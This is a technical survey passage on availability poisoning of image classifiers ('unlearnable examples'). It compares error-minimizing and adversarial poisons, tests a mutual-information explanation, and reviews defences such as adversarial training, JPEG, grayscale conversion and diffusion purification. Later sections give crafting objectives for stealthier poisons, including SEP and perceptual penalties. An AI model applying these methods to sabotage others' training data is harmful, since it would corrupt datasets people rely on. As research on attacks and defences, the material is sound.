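Error-minimizing noise is so consistent that a linear classifier can detect it even when it is added to a photograph. Adversarial noise is much harder to detect this way. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* describes adversarial poisons as having poor linear separability, close to that of clean data. This is roughly true of the poisoned images, on which a linear classifier scores 9 points higher than on clean images. It is not true of the noise alone, which a linear classifier fitted with 86.53 percent accuracy.

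The 82.48 percent result is harder to explain, especially since two of the researchers who reported it also worked on the 2026 paper that reports 56.96 percent. The scores on clean images are nearly the same, so differences in how they trained the linear classifier probably don't explain the gap. More likely, the two adversarial poisons were different.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that some poisoned datasets are linearly separable. Their theorem covers random noise that changes every brightness value by +ε or −ε, with one pattern for each class. For N images with d values each and C classes, the poisoned images are linearly separable with probability at least

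$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, each image would need roughly 250,000 values for the theorem to guarantee anything. In practice, a linear classifier built directly from the ten noise patterns labeled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial poisons, whose perturbations differ from image to image.

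A poison can also work when its noise is not linearly separable. In autoregressive noise, a class-specific rule determines each pixel value from its neighbors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could fit only 39.58 percent of these perturbations, compared with 53.88 percent of clean images. But a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached only 13.77 percent accuracy on clean images. Because a two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise, the researchers suggest that an effective perturbation needs to be simple, but not necessarily linearly separable.

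### Useful features in a poisoned network

If a poisoned network had learned only a shortcut, its internal features would be of little use on clean photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing all but the final layer of a poisoned network and training a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. They repeated the test with the weights saved after each pass over the poisoned data and reported the best result. For comparison, they trained a final layer on a network with random weights. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

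| Network and dataset | Random weights | Error-minimizing noise | Class-targeted adversarial poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.97 | 39.56 | 69.99 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 35.69 | 37.84 | 64.73 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.08 | 41.08 | 71.70 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 37.40 | 49.57 | 68.97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8.13 | 16.12 | 44.37 |

A ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing noise has features hardly better than random ones, and GoogLeNet's are worse. The networks trained on the adversarial poison all have features that distinguish the classes well, but their final layers attach those features to the wrong labels. This is consistent with the large recovery from relabeling the poison.

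The best result alone doesn't prove that a poison contains real features. Random noise with one pattern per class also gave 66.79 percent, but only with weights saved early in training, before the network came to depend on the noise. With the adversarial poison, the features kept improving throughout training. The experiment can't show whether these features came from the visible objects or the perturbations. It also isn't a practical way to repair a poisoned model, because Fowl and colleagues reached 82 percent by training a new network on only 5,000 clean images.

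Pretrained networks provide more evidence that error-minimizing noise competes with real features. Li and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise, and it reached 61.82 percent accuracy, compared with 84.10 percent when trained on clean data. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones. Training also changed the parameters of a randomly initialized network much less on the noisy images than on clean ones, as if the noise took little learning to fit. The parameters of a pretrained network, which already had features for recognizing objects, changed about as much on both.

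### Shallow and deep victims

The two signals differ most clearly in small networks. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* trained several kinds of victim network on CIFAR-10. The two- and three-layer networks were fully connected, so each first-layer unit had a separate weight for every brightness value. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from 1998, and ViT-B is a large vision transformer. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

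| Victim | No poison | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 56.75 |
| Three-layer network | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 62.02 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 73.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 17.41 |
| ViT-B | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.21 | 24.16 |

The adversarial poison lowers the two-layer network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while error-minimizing noise lowers it by almost 24 points. This suggests that even a shallow network can learn error-minimizing noise, whereas adversarial noise consists of features that only a more capable network can compute. The poisoner made the adversarial perturbations on a ResNet-18. A small network that can't compute the ResNet's features for cats can't learn to associate them with the label "dog".

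The largest drop in the adversarial column comes between the three-layer network and LeNet-5, which differ in type as well as depth, so the experiment doesn't show that deep networks pick up adversarial noise in their later layers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so it can recognize a local pattern wherever a random crop moves it, while a fully connected network has to learn the pattern separately at each position. ViT-B isn't convolutional, but it also applies the same weights to every patch.

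Autoregressive noise also barely affects shallow, fully connected networks, yet it seems to act through the early layers of a deep network such as a ResNet. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with some of its four blocks fixed. With autoregressive noise, clean accuracy was 79.27 percent when the first two blocks were fixed, but only 12.41 percent when the last two were.

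For error-minimizing noise, the same experiment gave 64.93 percent with the first two blocks fixed and 43.15 percent with the last two fixed, versus 18.47 percent for a network trained from scratch. Error-minimizing noise therefore also seems to work mainly through the early layers, though less exclusively. The experiment didn't include adversarial poisons, so there is no matching evidence about which layers of a deep network they affect.

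Zhu and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with the table. Their two-layer network fitted 97.52 percent of training images with error-maximizing noise, compared with 57.33 percent of clean ones. These figures don't measure how well the network would do on clean photographs it hadn't seen, but the extra 40 points must come from the noise. Different copies of the poison could explain this conflict too. It would be useful to train a fully connected victim on an adversarial poison made with a fully connected surrogate. If the victim's accuracy collapsed, the mismatch between surrogate and victim would explain the table better than depth does.

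### How quickly the victim learns the noise

Most papers report a victim's accuracy at the end of training but not earlier in training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes on each of 25 CIFAR-10 poisons and recorded both its highest and its final clean accuracy. To measure how fast it learned each poison, they recorded the first pass at which training loss fell below 0.5. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

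| Poison | Highest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial, 250 steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Class-targeted adversarial, 100 steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Error-minimizing, per image | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimizing, per class | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| Random color in each quarter of the image, per class | 24.51 | 11.45 |

The network reached a lower peak accuracy on poisons it learned faster. The paper calls these poisons "more effective" in this sense, because a victim who keeps the best version of the network can avoid much of the damage from a slow poison. Peak and final accuracy did not correlate well. By the end of training, the 250-step adversarial poison did more damage than per-image error-minimizing noise, but it allowed a much higher peak, which the network reached at about the eighth pass.

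This order fits the difference between the signals. The victim picks up error-minimizing noise almost at once and has little time to learn what the objects look like. With an adversarial poison, the victim has to learn the injected features, which are probably about as complex as the ordinary features of the images. It first becomes fairly good at recognizing clean photographs and then gets worse. The final-layer experiment suggests that it gets worse because it attaches features to the wrong labels, since the features keep improving.

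The relationship between speed and effectiveness is only a correlation across quite different poisons. Part of the correlation may be almost automatic, because a network that has already fitted the labels has little left to learn from the objects. The threshold of 0.5 was also arbitrary, and the network reached it within ten passes on nearly 85 percent of the poisons, so the measure does little to distinguish among them.

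### The mutual-information account

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* proposes one quantity to explain every kind of poison. Let g be the victim network without its final layer. The features of a clean image are Z = g(X), and those of its poisoned version are Z′ = g(X′). The mutual information between them is

$$I(Z,Z')=\int p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz'$$

The paper's claim is that effective poisons work by reducing this quantity, so that the poisoned features reveal less about the clean ones.

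A ResNet-18 has 512 such features, too many to estimate the integral directly. The paper therefore uses sliced mutual information. It projects the clean and poisoned feature vectors onto random directions, which turns each vector into a single number, and sorts the numbers into 100 bins. It estimates the mutual information from the counts and averages over 2,000 slices. It does this separately for each class, then averages the results across classes. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

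Clean CIFAR-10 scored 0.7122, random noise 0.6747, error-minimizing noise 0.6400 and the adversarial poison 0.5871. The paper's own poison, MI-UE, scored lowest, at 0.4969. Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the loss of accuracy was 0.78. A rank correlation compares only the order of the items and equals 1 if both orders are the same.

The correlation of 0.78 depends heavily on two of the ten points: random noise, which hardly harms the victim, and MI-UE, a poison designed to lower mutual information. Without them, the correlation among the remaining eight poisons is 0.57, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven. The paper also compares its 0.78 with correlations for linear separability of 0.03, measured on the noise alone, and 0.28, measured on the poisoned images, but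 those two figures leave out random noise. On the same nine poisons, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70, so it still predicts damage better than separability does.

### Does lower mutual information cause the damage?

A correlation across methods can't settle this, because the poisons differ in many other ways. The measurement is also made after the network g has trained on the poison, so low mutual information could result from the victim learning to treat clean and poisoned images differently.

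*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* tests this directly by penalizing mutual information while making the noise. For error-minimizing noise, the penalty lowered mutual information from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and the victim's accuracy from 24.17 to 15.62 percent. For the adversarial poison, accuracy fell only from 11.21 to 10.01 percent, but it had almost no room to fall. This is better evidence than the correlation, though the penalty may change the noise in other ways that lower accuracy. But the penalized error-minimizing noise has lower mutual information than the ordinary adversarial poison (0.5336 against 0.5871) and still leaves the victim with higher accuracy (15.62 percent against 11.21).

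Adversarial training gives a stronger counterexample. Error-minimizing noise lowers mutual information by about the same amount under ordinary training (0.0722) and adversarial training (0.0731), but it lowers accuracy by 70 points under ordinary training and by half a point under adversarial training. Random noise also causes a larger drop in mutual information under adversarial training, which may account for part of the 0.0731. Even so, similar reductions in mutual information can accompany either a large loss of accuracy or almost none.

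The paper supports its account with a theorem, which assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that poisoning adds a Gaussian shift to them. Under these and some further assumptions, the error on clean data satisfies

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac{1}{2}d(Z,Z')$$

where R is the expected error, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and d measures how far apart the two feature distributions are. Lower mutual information raises this upper limit, so the theorem permits more errors but doesn't force the network to make any. For ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The mutual information would have to be above 2 before the limit ruled anything out.

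A second theorem, the basis for MI-UE, shows that if the poisoned features of a class are nearly Gaussian, making them vary less lowers an upper limit on mutual information. The paper argues that normalization inside modern networks makes the Gaussian assumption reasonable and that the method doesn't strictly depend on it.

The account fits error-minimizing noise better than adversarial poisons. For error-minimizing noise, the drop in mutual information grows from 0.0372 for a linear classifier to 0.0722 for a ResNet-18, and the loss of accuracy grows with it. The paper gives no such figures for adversarial poisons, although their strength depends more on the victim model.

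Another difficulty is that mutual information doesn't change if we add the same vector to every value of one variable. A class-targeted poison does roughly that when it moves a whole class toward the features of another. In the theorem's Gaussian model, a poison could move the features of all dog images by the same amount, into the region where cats normally lie, without changing the mutual information within the class. Only the distance term d would change.

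## Which countermeasures undo which poison

A victim who suspects a poison can change the training method, alter the images before training or add clean data. Adversarial training and JPEG compression undo most of the damage from adversarial poisons. Converting the images to grayscale undoes error-minimizing noise with less loss of accuracy, but it does almost nothing against adversarial poisons. Common augmentations do little against either type of poison.

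### The guarantee for adversarial training

Tao and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every poison within a known budget. Suppose each poisoned image x′ᵢ lies within ε of its original xᵢ and keeps the label yᵢ. Then for any classifier f,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(f(x_i),y_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x'_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(z),y_i)$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on the clean images, which the victim has never seen. The right side is the loss that adversarial training on the poisoned images minimizes.

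The proof uses the symmetry of distance. If x′ᵢ lies within ε of xᵢ, then xᵢ lies within ε of x′ᵢ. The original image is then one of the points z over which the maximum is taken, so its loss can't exceed that maximum. Averaging over the images gives the inequality. Tao and colleagues state the inequality for whole distributions instead of finite training sets, but the argument is the same. The proof doesn't depend on how the poisoner chose the perturbations.

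The inequality is useful only if the victim can make the right side small, which is hard on CIFAR-10. Even without a poison, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifies only about half of the test images correctly under attack at 8/255. An adversarial error that high on the poisoned data would guarantee a clean accuracy of only about 50 percent. The measured clean accuracy for class-targeted poisons is 83 or 84 percent, so the bound is very loose. PGD also only approximates the maximum, and the victim still has to generalize from the training images to new ones.

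Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, which Fowl and colleagues note falls from 76.13 to 47.91 percent for a ResNet-50 trained this way on clean ImageNet. It takes far more computation too. With the seven PGD steps that Tao and colleagues use, each update needs about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

The perturbations allowed in adversarial training also have to be large enough to remove the shortcut. Tao and colleagues returned to the images that stack a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, where ordinary networks learn only the digit. Adversarial training with a max-norm budget of 0.3 over the whole image didn't help: a VGG-16 still scored 51.6 percent when the digits were random. When they let the perturbations change the digit freely but not the photograph, the score rose to 91.2 percent.

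### How large the defense budget should be

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* varied the defense budget while keeping the poison budget at 8/255. Its figures below are a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Defense budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 9.95 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 52.81 | 22.48 | 17.39 |
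| 4/255 | 89.77 | 84.29 | 88.14 | 31.79 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.42 | 85.48 | 45.55 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 84.57 | 82.70 | 70.56 |

The guarantee applies only to the last row, at a budget of 8/255, but the adversarial poison does the least harm at 4/255. There, the victim's accuracy is 1.6 points below that of a model trained the same way on clean data. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowers the victim's accuracy by another 5.4 points. Most of that drop comes from adversarial training itself, since the model trained on clean data also loses 4.7 points. A budget of 2/255 is too small to counter either of the two older poisons, and it helps less against the adversarial one than 4/255 does.

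Tao and colleagues found the same ratio with Euclidean perturbations. The best defense budget was about 0.25 against adversarial and hypocritical poisons with a budget of 0.5.

Their Gaussian model suggests why a defense budget smaller than the poison budget can be enough. An adversarial shift of size p moves the mean of each weak feature from η to η − p. If p is larger than η, the feature indicates the wrong class with strength p − η. Once the defense budget reaches p − η, the trainer's perturbation cancels that strength and the best linear classifier ignores the feature. So for a shift of 2η, half the poison budget is enough. Nobody can measure η for photographs, so the model doesn't predict a ratio of one half for CIFAR-10.

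MI-UE shows that the guarantee may offer little protection in practice. Even though the defense budget matches the poison's at 8/255, the victim scores 14.5 points lower than a network adversarially trained on clean data. The inequality still holds, but the network presumably can't reach a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images. Hypocritical perturbations exploit a different gap by lowering the victim's accuracy under attack while leaving its clean accuracy high.

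Zhu and colleagues asked when a defense budget is too small. They proved that a poisoner with four times the defense budget can make class-wise noise that stays linearly separable whatever perturbation the trainer adds. For N images with d values each, C classes and a defense budget of ε, the proof requires

$$e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC}$$

On CIFAR-10 the theorem applies only if ε is above about 48/255, which is larger than the usual budgets, although Zhu and colleagues present their CIFAR-10 results as confirming it. In those results, a victim trained on error-minimizing noise without data augmentation reached 10.13 percent accuracy with a defense budget of 2/255, 18.64 percent at 3/255 and 69.92 percent at 4/255. Accuracy peaked at 76.53 percent with a budget of 6/255 and fell to 67.23 percent at 12/255.

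A victim who doesn't know the poison budget should therefore try several defense budgets, starting well below 8/255. Some variants of adversarial training also do slightly better than the standard method. Friendly adversarial training, which uses attacks just strong enough to fool the network, reached 86.05 percent on Tao and colleagues' class-targeted poison and 88.98 percent on their hypocritical one, both about two points above the standard method.

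### Augmentation, added noise and private training

Fowl and colleagues tested several countermeasures that take less compute on class-targeted CIFAR-10 poisons with a budget of 8/255. The figures are a ResNet-18's clean accuracy in percent.

| Countermeasure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.25 |
| Random noise | 6.55 |
| Cutout | 8.11 |
| CutMix | 10.09 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 |
| Mixup | 15.86 |
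| Differentially private training | 24.61 |
| Adversarial training | 83.01 |

Cutout removes part of each training image, but the perturbation in the rest is evidently enough to poison the victim. Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. In both, the injected features remain paired with a share of the wrong label, which may explain why these methods barely weaken the poison. The three augmentations don't help much against error-minimizing noise either. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, victims trained with one of them reached 22.90 to 27.22 percent accuracy.

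Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise to the result, which limits how far any single example can move the network. This makes sense when only a few examples are poisoned. Here every image is poisoned, and images of the same class push the network in similar directions, so limiting each one separately leaves much of their combined effect.

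UEraser, one of the augmentations designed specifically against availability poisons, makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it restored accuracy to 86.37 percent on data poisoned with error-minimizing noise, but only to 47.46 percent with error-maximizing noise.

Their own method adversarially trains a small two-layer network on the poisoned data, attacks that network to produce a new perturbation for each image, and trains the real victim on the result with strong augmentation. It reached 88.01 percent on error-minimizing noise and 61.19 percent on error-maximizing noise. The difference makes sense if the method mainly disrupts patterns a shallow network can learn. Adversarial poisons made on a ResNet barely affect shallow, fully connected victims, so the small network probably misses much of their signal.

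Orthogonal projection has a similar weakness. It fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and removes its most predictive directions from every image. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports 71.70 percent accuracy after this treatment when the poison is error-minimizing noise, but only about 20 percent for some other poisons, including adversarial ones.

### JPEG, grayscale and the frequency of the noise

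Compression takes much less compute than adversarial training because the victim processes each image once and then trains normally. Liu and colleagues tested simple compression against 12 poisoning methods, and it restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73 percent on average. The best type of compression depended on how far the poisoner had trained the surrogate.

The explanation involves spatial frequency. A low-frequency pattern changes slowly across an image, like a broad patch of color, and a high-frequency pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns first. Error-minimizing noise comes from a surrogate that has barely begun training, so it is mostly low-frequency. Adversarial and hypocritical perturbations come from a fully trained surrogate, which also responds to fine detail, and they contain more high-frequency noise.

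JPEG is designed to discard fine detail. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for higher frequencies, where people notice errors less.

By a rough calculation, a perturbation that changes each of a block's 64 brightness values by at most 8 can change the strength of any one pattern by at most 64. At JPEG quality 10, a strong compression setting, the standard brightness table uses steps above 128 for 45 of the 64 patterns. If one of those patterns is absent from a block of the original photograph, even the largest possible change to its strength rounds back to zero. Lower-frequency patterns have steps as small as 50, so a perturbation can survive in them.

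Grayscale conversion removes differences between the color channels but keeps fine detail in brightness. It should therefore work on noise that consists mainly of color patches and fail on noise that also alters brightness. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) provides a separate check of both methods on CIFAR-10. Its figures are clean accuracy after supervised training, in percent.

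| Countermeasure | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Class-targeted poison | Class-targeted AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 18.47 | 6.94 | 10.44 |
| Grayscale | 92.97 | 91.09 | 9.97 | 9.87 |
| JPEG | 85.15 | 81.30 | 84.65 | 84.71 |
| UEraser | 79.88 | 72.02 | 61.80 | 63.25 |

Converting images to grayscale nearly eliminates the effect of error-minimizing noise and lowers accuracy on clean data by only 1.6 points. JPEG compression nearly eliminates the effect of the class-targeted poison. A network trained on compressed poisoned images scores half a point below one trained on compressed clean images, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the compression.

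JPEG also works fairly well on error-minimizing noise, even though that noise is mostly low-frequency. This is probably because JPEG rounds color more coarsely than brightness. JPEG is the safer choice when the victim doesn't know which poison was used, but against error-minimizing noise it leaves accuracy about ten points lower than grayscale does.

The surrogate's training stage does not fully predict which countermeasure will work. In the same tests, accuracy on TUE, a poison made with the help of a contrastive model, was only 27.31 percent with grayscale but 82.56 percent with JPEG. The victim's training method matters too. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* found that Gaussian blur was the best of its countermeasures when the victim used contrastive learning, whereas Gaussian smoothing barely helped Fowl and colleagues' supervised victim.

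That failure is surprising if adversarial noise is mostly high-frequency, since blurring also suppresses fine detail. Blurring may fail because a mild blur only weakens the pattern, which a network can still learn, whereas rounding can remove it completely.

The victim can choose a milder JPEG setting to keep more detail. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raising the quality from 10 to 30 increased accuracy from 83.12 to 88.17 percent for clean data and from 82.94 to 86.30 percent for error-minimizing noise. The paper doesn't include this comparison for adversarial poisons, whose finer noise might survive better at higher quality.

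Liu and colleagues also found that JPEG compression gave a weaker recovery on larger photographs, in tests on part of ImageNet. They tried poisons adapted to survive compression, but these didn't reliably defeat it. A poisoner could instead restrict adversarial noise to low frequencies.

### Detecting the poison first

Adversarial training, JPEG compression and grayscale conversion all reduce accuracy somewhat if the data are clean, so the victim benefits from checking for poisoning first. Zhu and colleagues train a two-layer network on the suspect data and treat training accuracy above 70 percent as a sign of poisoning. The network's training accuracy was well below that threshold on clean CIFAR-10 and above 97 percent on every poison they tested.

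The other test shifts every value in the training images up or down by half the brightness range, then checks the network on a held-out part of the same data without the shift. Networks trained on clean data scored 42 to 49 percent. Networks trained on data with error-maximizing noise scored above 99 percent, because they could still recognize the injected pattern after the shift had ruined most of the visible content.

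When at least 60 percent of the images in a mixed dataset were poisoned, the subtraction test flagged all five poisons it was tried on, but none of them was an adversarial poison. Neither test requires clean data. A victim with even a few hundred clean, labeled photographs can then easily choose between grayscale and JPEG, because the wrong choice can leave accuracy near chance.

### Purification with generative models

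A purifier rebuilds each training image with a generative model. *The Devil's Advocate* tests AVATAR, which adds Gaussian noise to the poisoned image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise back into natural images. The noise is meant to drown out the much smaller perturbation. D-VAE uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a limited code and reconstructs it, losing some detail.

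In *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), AVATAR with ordinary training usually matched or beat adversarial training. It also undid robust error-minimizing noise, the poison that adversarial training handled worst. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* has more recent CIFAR-10 figures for both purifiers, shown here as clean accuracy in percent.

| Training set | No countermeasure | AVATAR | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
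| Clean | 94.45 | 89.15 | 93.29 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17 | 86.62 | 91.42 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41 | 88.38 | 91.11 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 86.18 | 84.86 |

On clean data, AVATAR lowers accuracy by about 5 points and D-VAE by only about 1. D-VAE is better on error-minimizing and autoregressive noise, and AVATAR is slightly better on MI-UE. Both recover far more accuracy on MI-UE than adversarial training does at any budget tested.

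The comparison has no row for adversarial poisons, so it doesn't show whether purification beats the 88.14 percent that adversarial training reached on them at 4/255. Purifiers seem likely to do well, since researchers had already used diffusion models to clean adversarial examples at test time. But the diffusion model has to learn what natural images look like from a separate collection, and a victim with unusual images, such as medical scans, may not have a suitable one.

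Purification can also fail when the poison isn't a faint pattern added to the image. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) describes IRP, a poison based on imperfectly restored images. Purifying it with AVATAR raised accuracy to only 54.78 percent. It isn't obvious how a purifier that removes small perturbations could correct changes in the sharpness of a whole image.

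### Adding clean data

The simplest countermeasure is to add clean images to the training set. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a common belief that 20 percent clean data is enough to nullify availability poisons. Fowl and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this, since their victim still reached 88 percent accuracy when only a fifth of CIFAR-10 was clean. When only a tenth was clean, adding the poisoned images raised accuracy from 82.30 to 85.34 percent, a small gain but more than thirty times the margins reported for either figure. This fits poorly with their conclusion that victims would have done just as well to discard the poisoned images. A victim with few clean images therefore has some reason to keep the poisoned ones, especially alongside another countermeasure. Tao and colleagues recommend adding clean data to adversarial training, and doing so improved its accuracy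 on poisoned house-number photographs.

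## Making adversarial poisons harder to see

Noise within a budget of 8/255 can be easy to see in one photograph and invisible in another. A poisoner can hide it better by using a smaller budget, limiting some measure of visible difference, or choosing which spatial frequencies to change. Of these methods, only smaller budgets have good evidence for adversarial poisons.

### What a per-pixel limit misses

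Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the overall size of a change, not just its largest value. If r is the root-mean-square change in steps of the 255-step scale, then

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}\ \text{decibels}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Noise that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, the lowest possible within that budget. But PSNR doesn't measure where the change falls or what pattern it forms.

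Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images, a and b, in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance of the brightness, σ_ab is the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1.

Suppose a poisoner randomly moves each brightness value up or down by 8 steps. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40 steps, SSIM is about 0.98. In a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 2, it falls to about 0.51. If the poisoner instead raises every value in a mid-gray patch by 8 steps, SSIM is about 0.998. All three changes have the same max-norm and PSNR.

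LPIPS measures the distance between a trained network's normalized activations for two images. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) computes it with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower means more similar.

### Building the limit into the attack

The poisoner can add a visibility penalty to the class-targeted objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L(\theta^*,x+\delta,g(y))+\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

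Here d is a distance such as LPIPS or 1 − SSIM, τ is the largest distance that carries no penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a penalty of this kind in test-time attacks, along with a version of PGD that projects each image back inside an LPIPS limit. Enforcing a max-norm budget only requires clipping each value. Projection is harder with LPIPS because a neural network defines the limit, so no simple formula gives the nearest allowed image.

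Frequency limits are easier to enforce. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, writes a perturbation as a sum of wave patterns. To keep only the slow ones, the poisoner sets the other coefficients to zero and transforms back:

$$\delta\leftarrow C^{-1}\big(M\odot C(\delta)\big)$$

C is the transform, and M is 1 for the coefficients to keep and 0 for the rest. After M is applied, some values may exceed the budget. Clipping them would reintroduce fine detail, so the poisoner should scale down the whole pattern instead.

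*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) limited test-time attacks to low frequencies and found that random noise fooled classifiers most often when it contained only about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, that leaves 4 by 4 coefficients per color, or 48 in total instead of 3,072.

A penalty can also push noise toward fine detail. *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations* (2023) penalizes changes to low-frequency coefficients because people notice high-frequency noise less. It attacks neural image compression, not classifier training.

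### Self-Ensemble Protection at 2/255

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, made a much stronger adversarial poison for small budgets. Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP) trains one surrogate and saves copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. Instead of following the gradient of the finished network alone, PGD follows the combined gradient of all the checkpoints:

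$$\sum_{k}\nabla_x L\big(f^{k}(x),\,g(y)\big)$$

where fᵏ is checkpoint k. On CIFAR-10 the target g(y) is five places further along the class list, so the ten classes form five pairs, and the attack pushes the classes in each pair toward each other.

The finished method replaces this loss with feature alignment. Let hᵏ(x) be the output of checkpoint k just before its final layer, and let h̄ᵏ be the average of that output over the training images of the target class. The poisoner then lowers

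$$\sum_k\big\|h^{k}(x)-\bar h^{k}_{g(y)}\big\|^2$$

which gives a dog image the internal features of a typical image from the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues list SEP as error-minimizing, but both of its objectives pull the image toward a wrong class, so the noise is class-targeted adversarial noise.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods at 2/255 with roughly equal computation for crafting the noise, though the 30-network ensemble needed far more computation for training. The figures are clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

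| Method | Surrogates trained | ResNet-18 victim | VGG16 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison | 1 | 41.35 | 52.22 |
| Ensemble of 30 separate networks | 30 | 16.32 | 29.19 |
| SEP, 30 checkpoints | 1 | 19.92 | 28.12 |
| SEP with feature alignment | 1 | 16.91 | 26.82 |
| SEP with feature alignment and variance reduction | 1 | 14.68 | 23.66 |

Variance reduction takes 15 trial steps before each real step, using randomly chosen checkpoints and correcting for how much each differs from the average. Most of the improvement comes from the checkpoints themselves.

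Chen and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since the checkpoints' gradients are almost orthogonal. That is weak evidence, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost orthogonal too. The ablation is more convincing. Crawford and colleagues' work on "adversarial bugs", perturbations that affect only the attacked network, suggests a reason. These bugs are much more common at small perturbation budgets, and combining gradients should favor patterns that work on many networks instead. Consistent with this, SEP's lead shrinks at 8/255, where it leaves 4.73 percent accuracy, compared with 6.25 for Fowl and colleagues' untargeted poison and 7.25 for their class-targeted one.

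The results at 2/255 are less consistent on other data. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 21.16 percent accuracy, but a VGG16 reached 66.73 percent, not far below the roughly 75 percent that networks reach on clean data. In a test that poisoned ten of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on those classes ranged from 8.80 to 30.80 percent across five architectures.

Chen and colleagues call the noise invisible "even under meticulous inspection". They support this with sample pictures, including ImageNet photographs with plain backgrounds, where noise is hardest to hide. They report no perceptual scores, but the noise budget guarantees a PSNR of at least 42.1 decibels.

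### Poisons with perceptual limits

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds perceptual measures into the crafting step. Its poison, DUNE, starts with a class-targeted perturbation of at most 8/255 that pushes each image toward the class three places along. It then adds a color shift, with one fixed number per color channel, that is the same for every image in a class. A gradient-free search chooses the shift that best moves the class toward the same wrong target, so both parts of the poison are adversarial.

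The search penalizes a color shift if PSNR falls below 20 decibels, SSIM falls below 0.80, or LPIPS rises above 0.03. These limits apply only to the color shift, not to the finished image, and they seem quite loose. A PSNR of 20 decibels allows a typical change of 25.5/255, more than three times the usual budget. A mid-gray patch shifted by that much still has an SSIM of about 0.98. The LPIPS limit is tighter, but exceeding it by 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the loss, so a small gain in the attack can outweigh the penalty.

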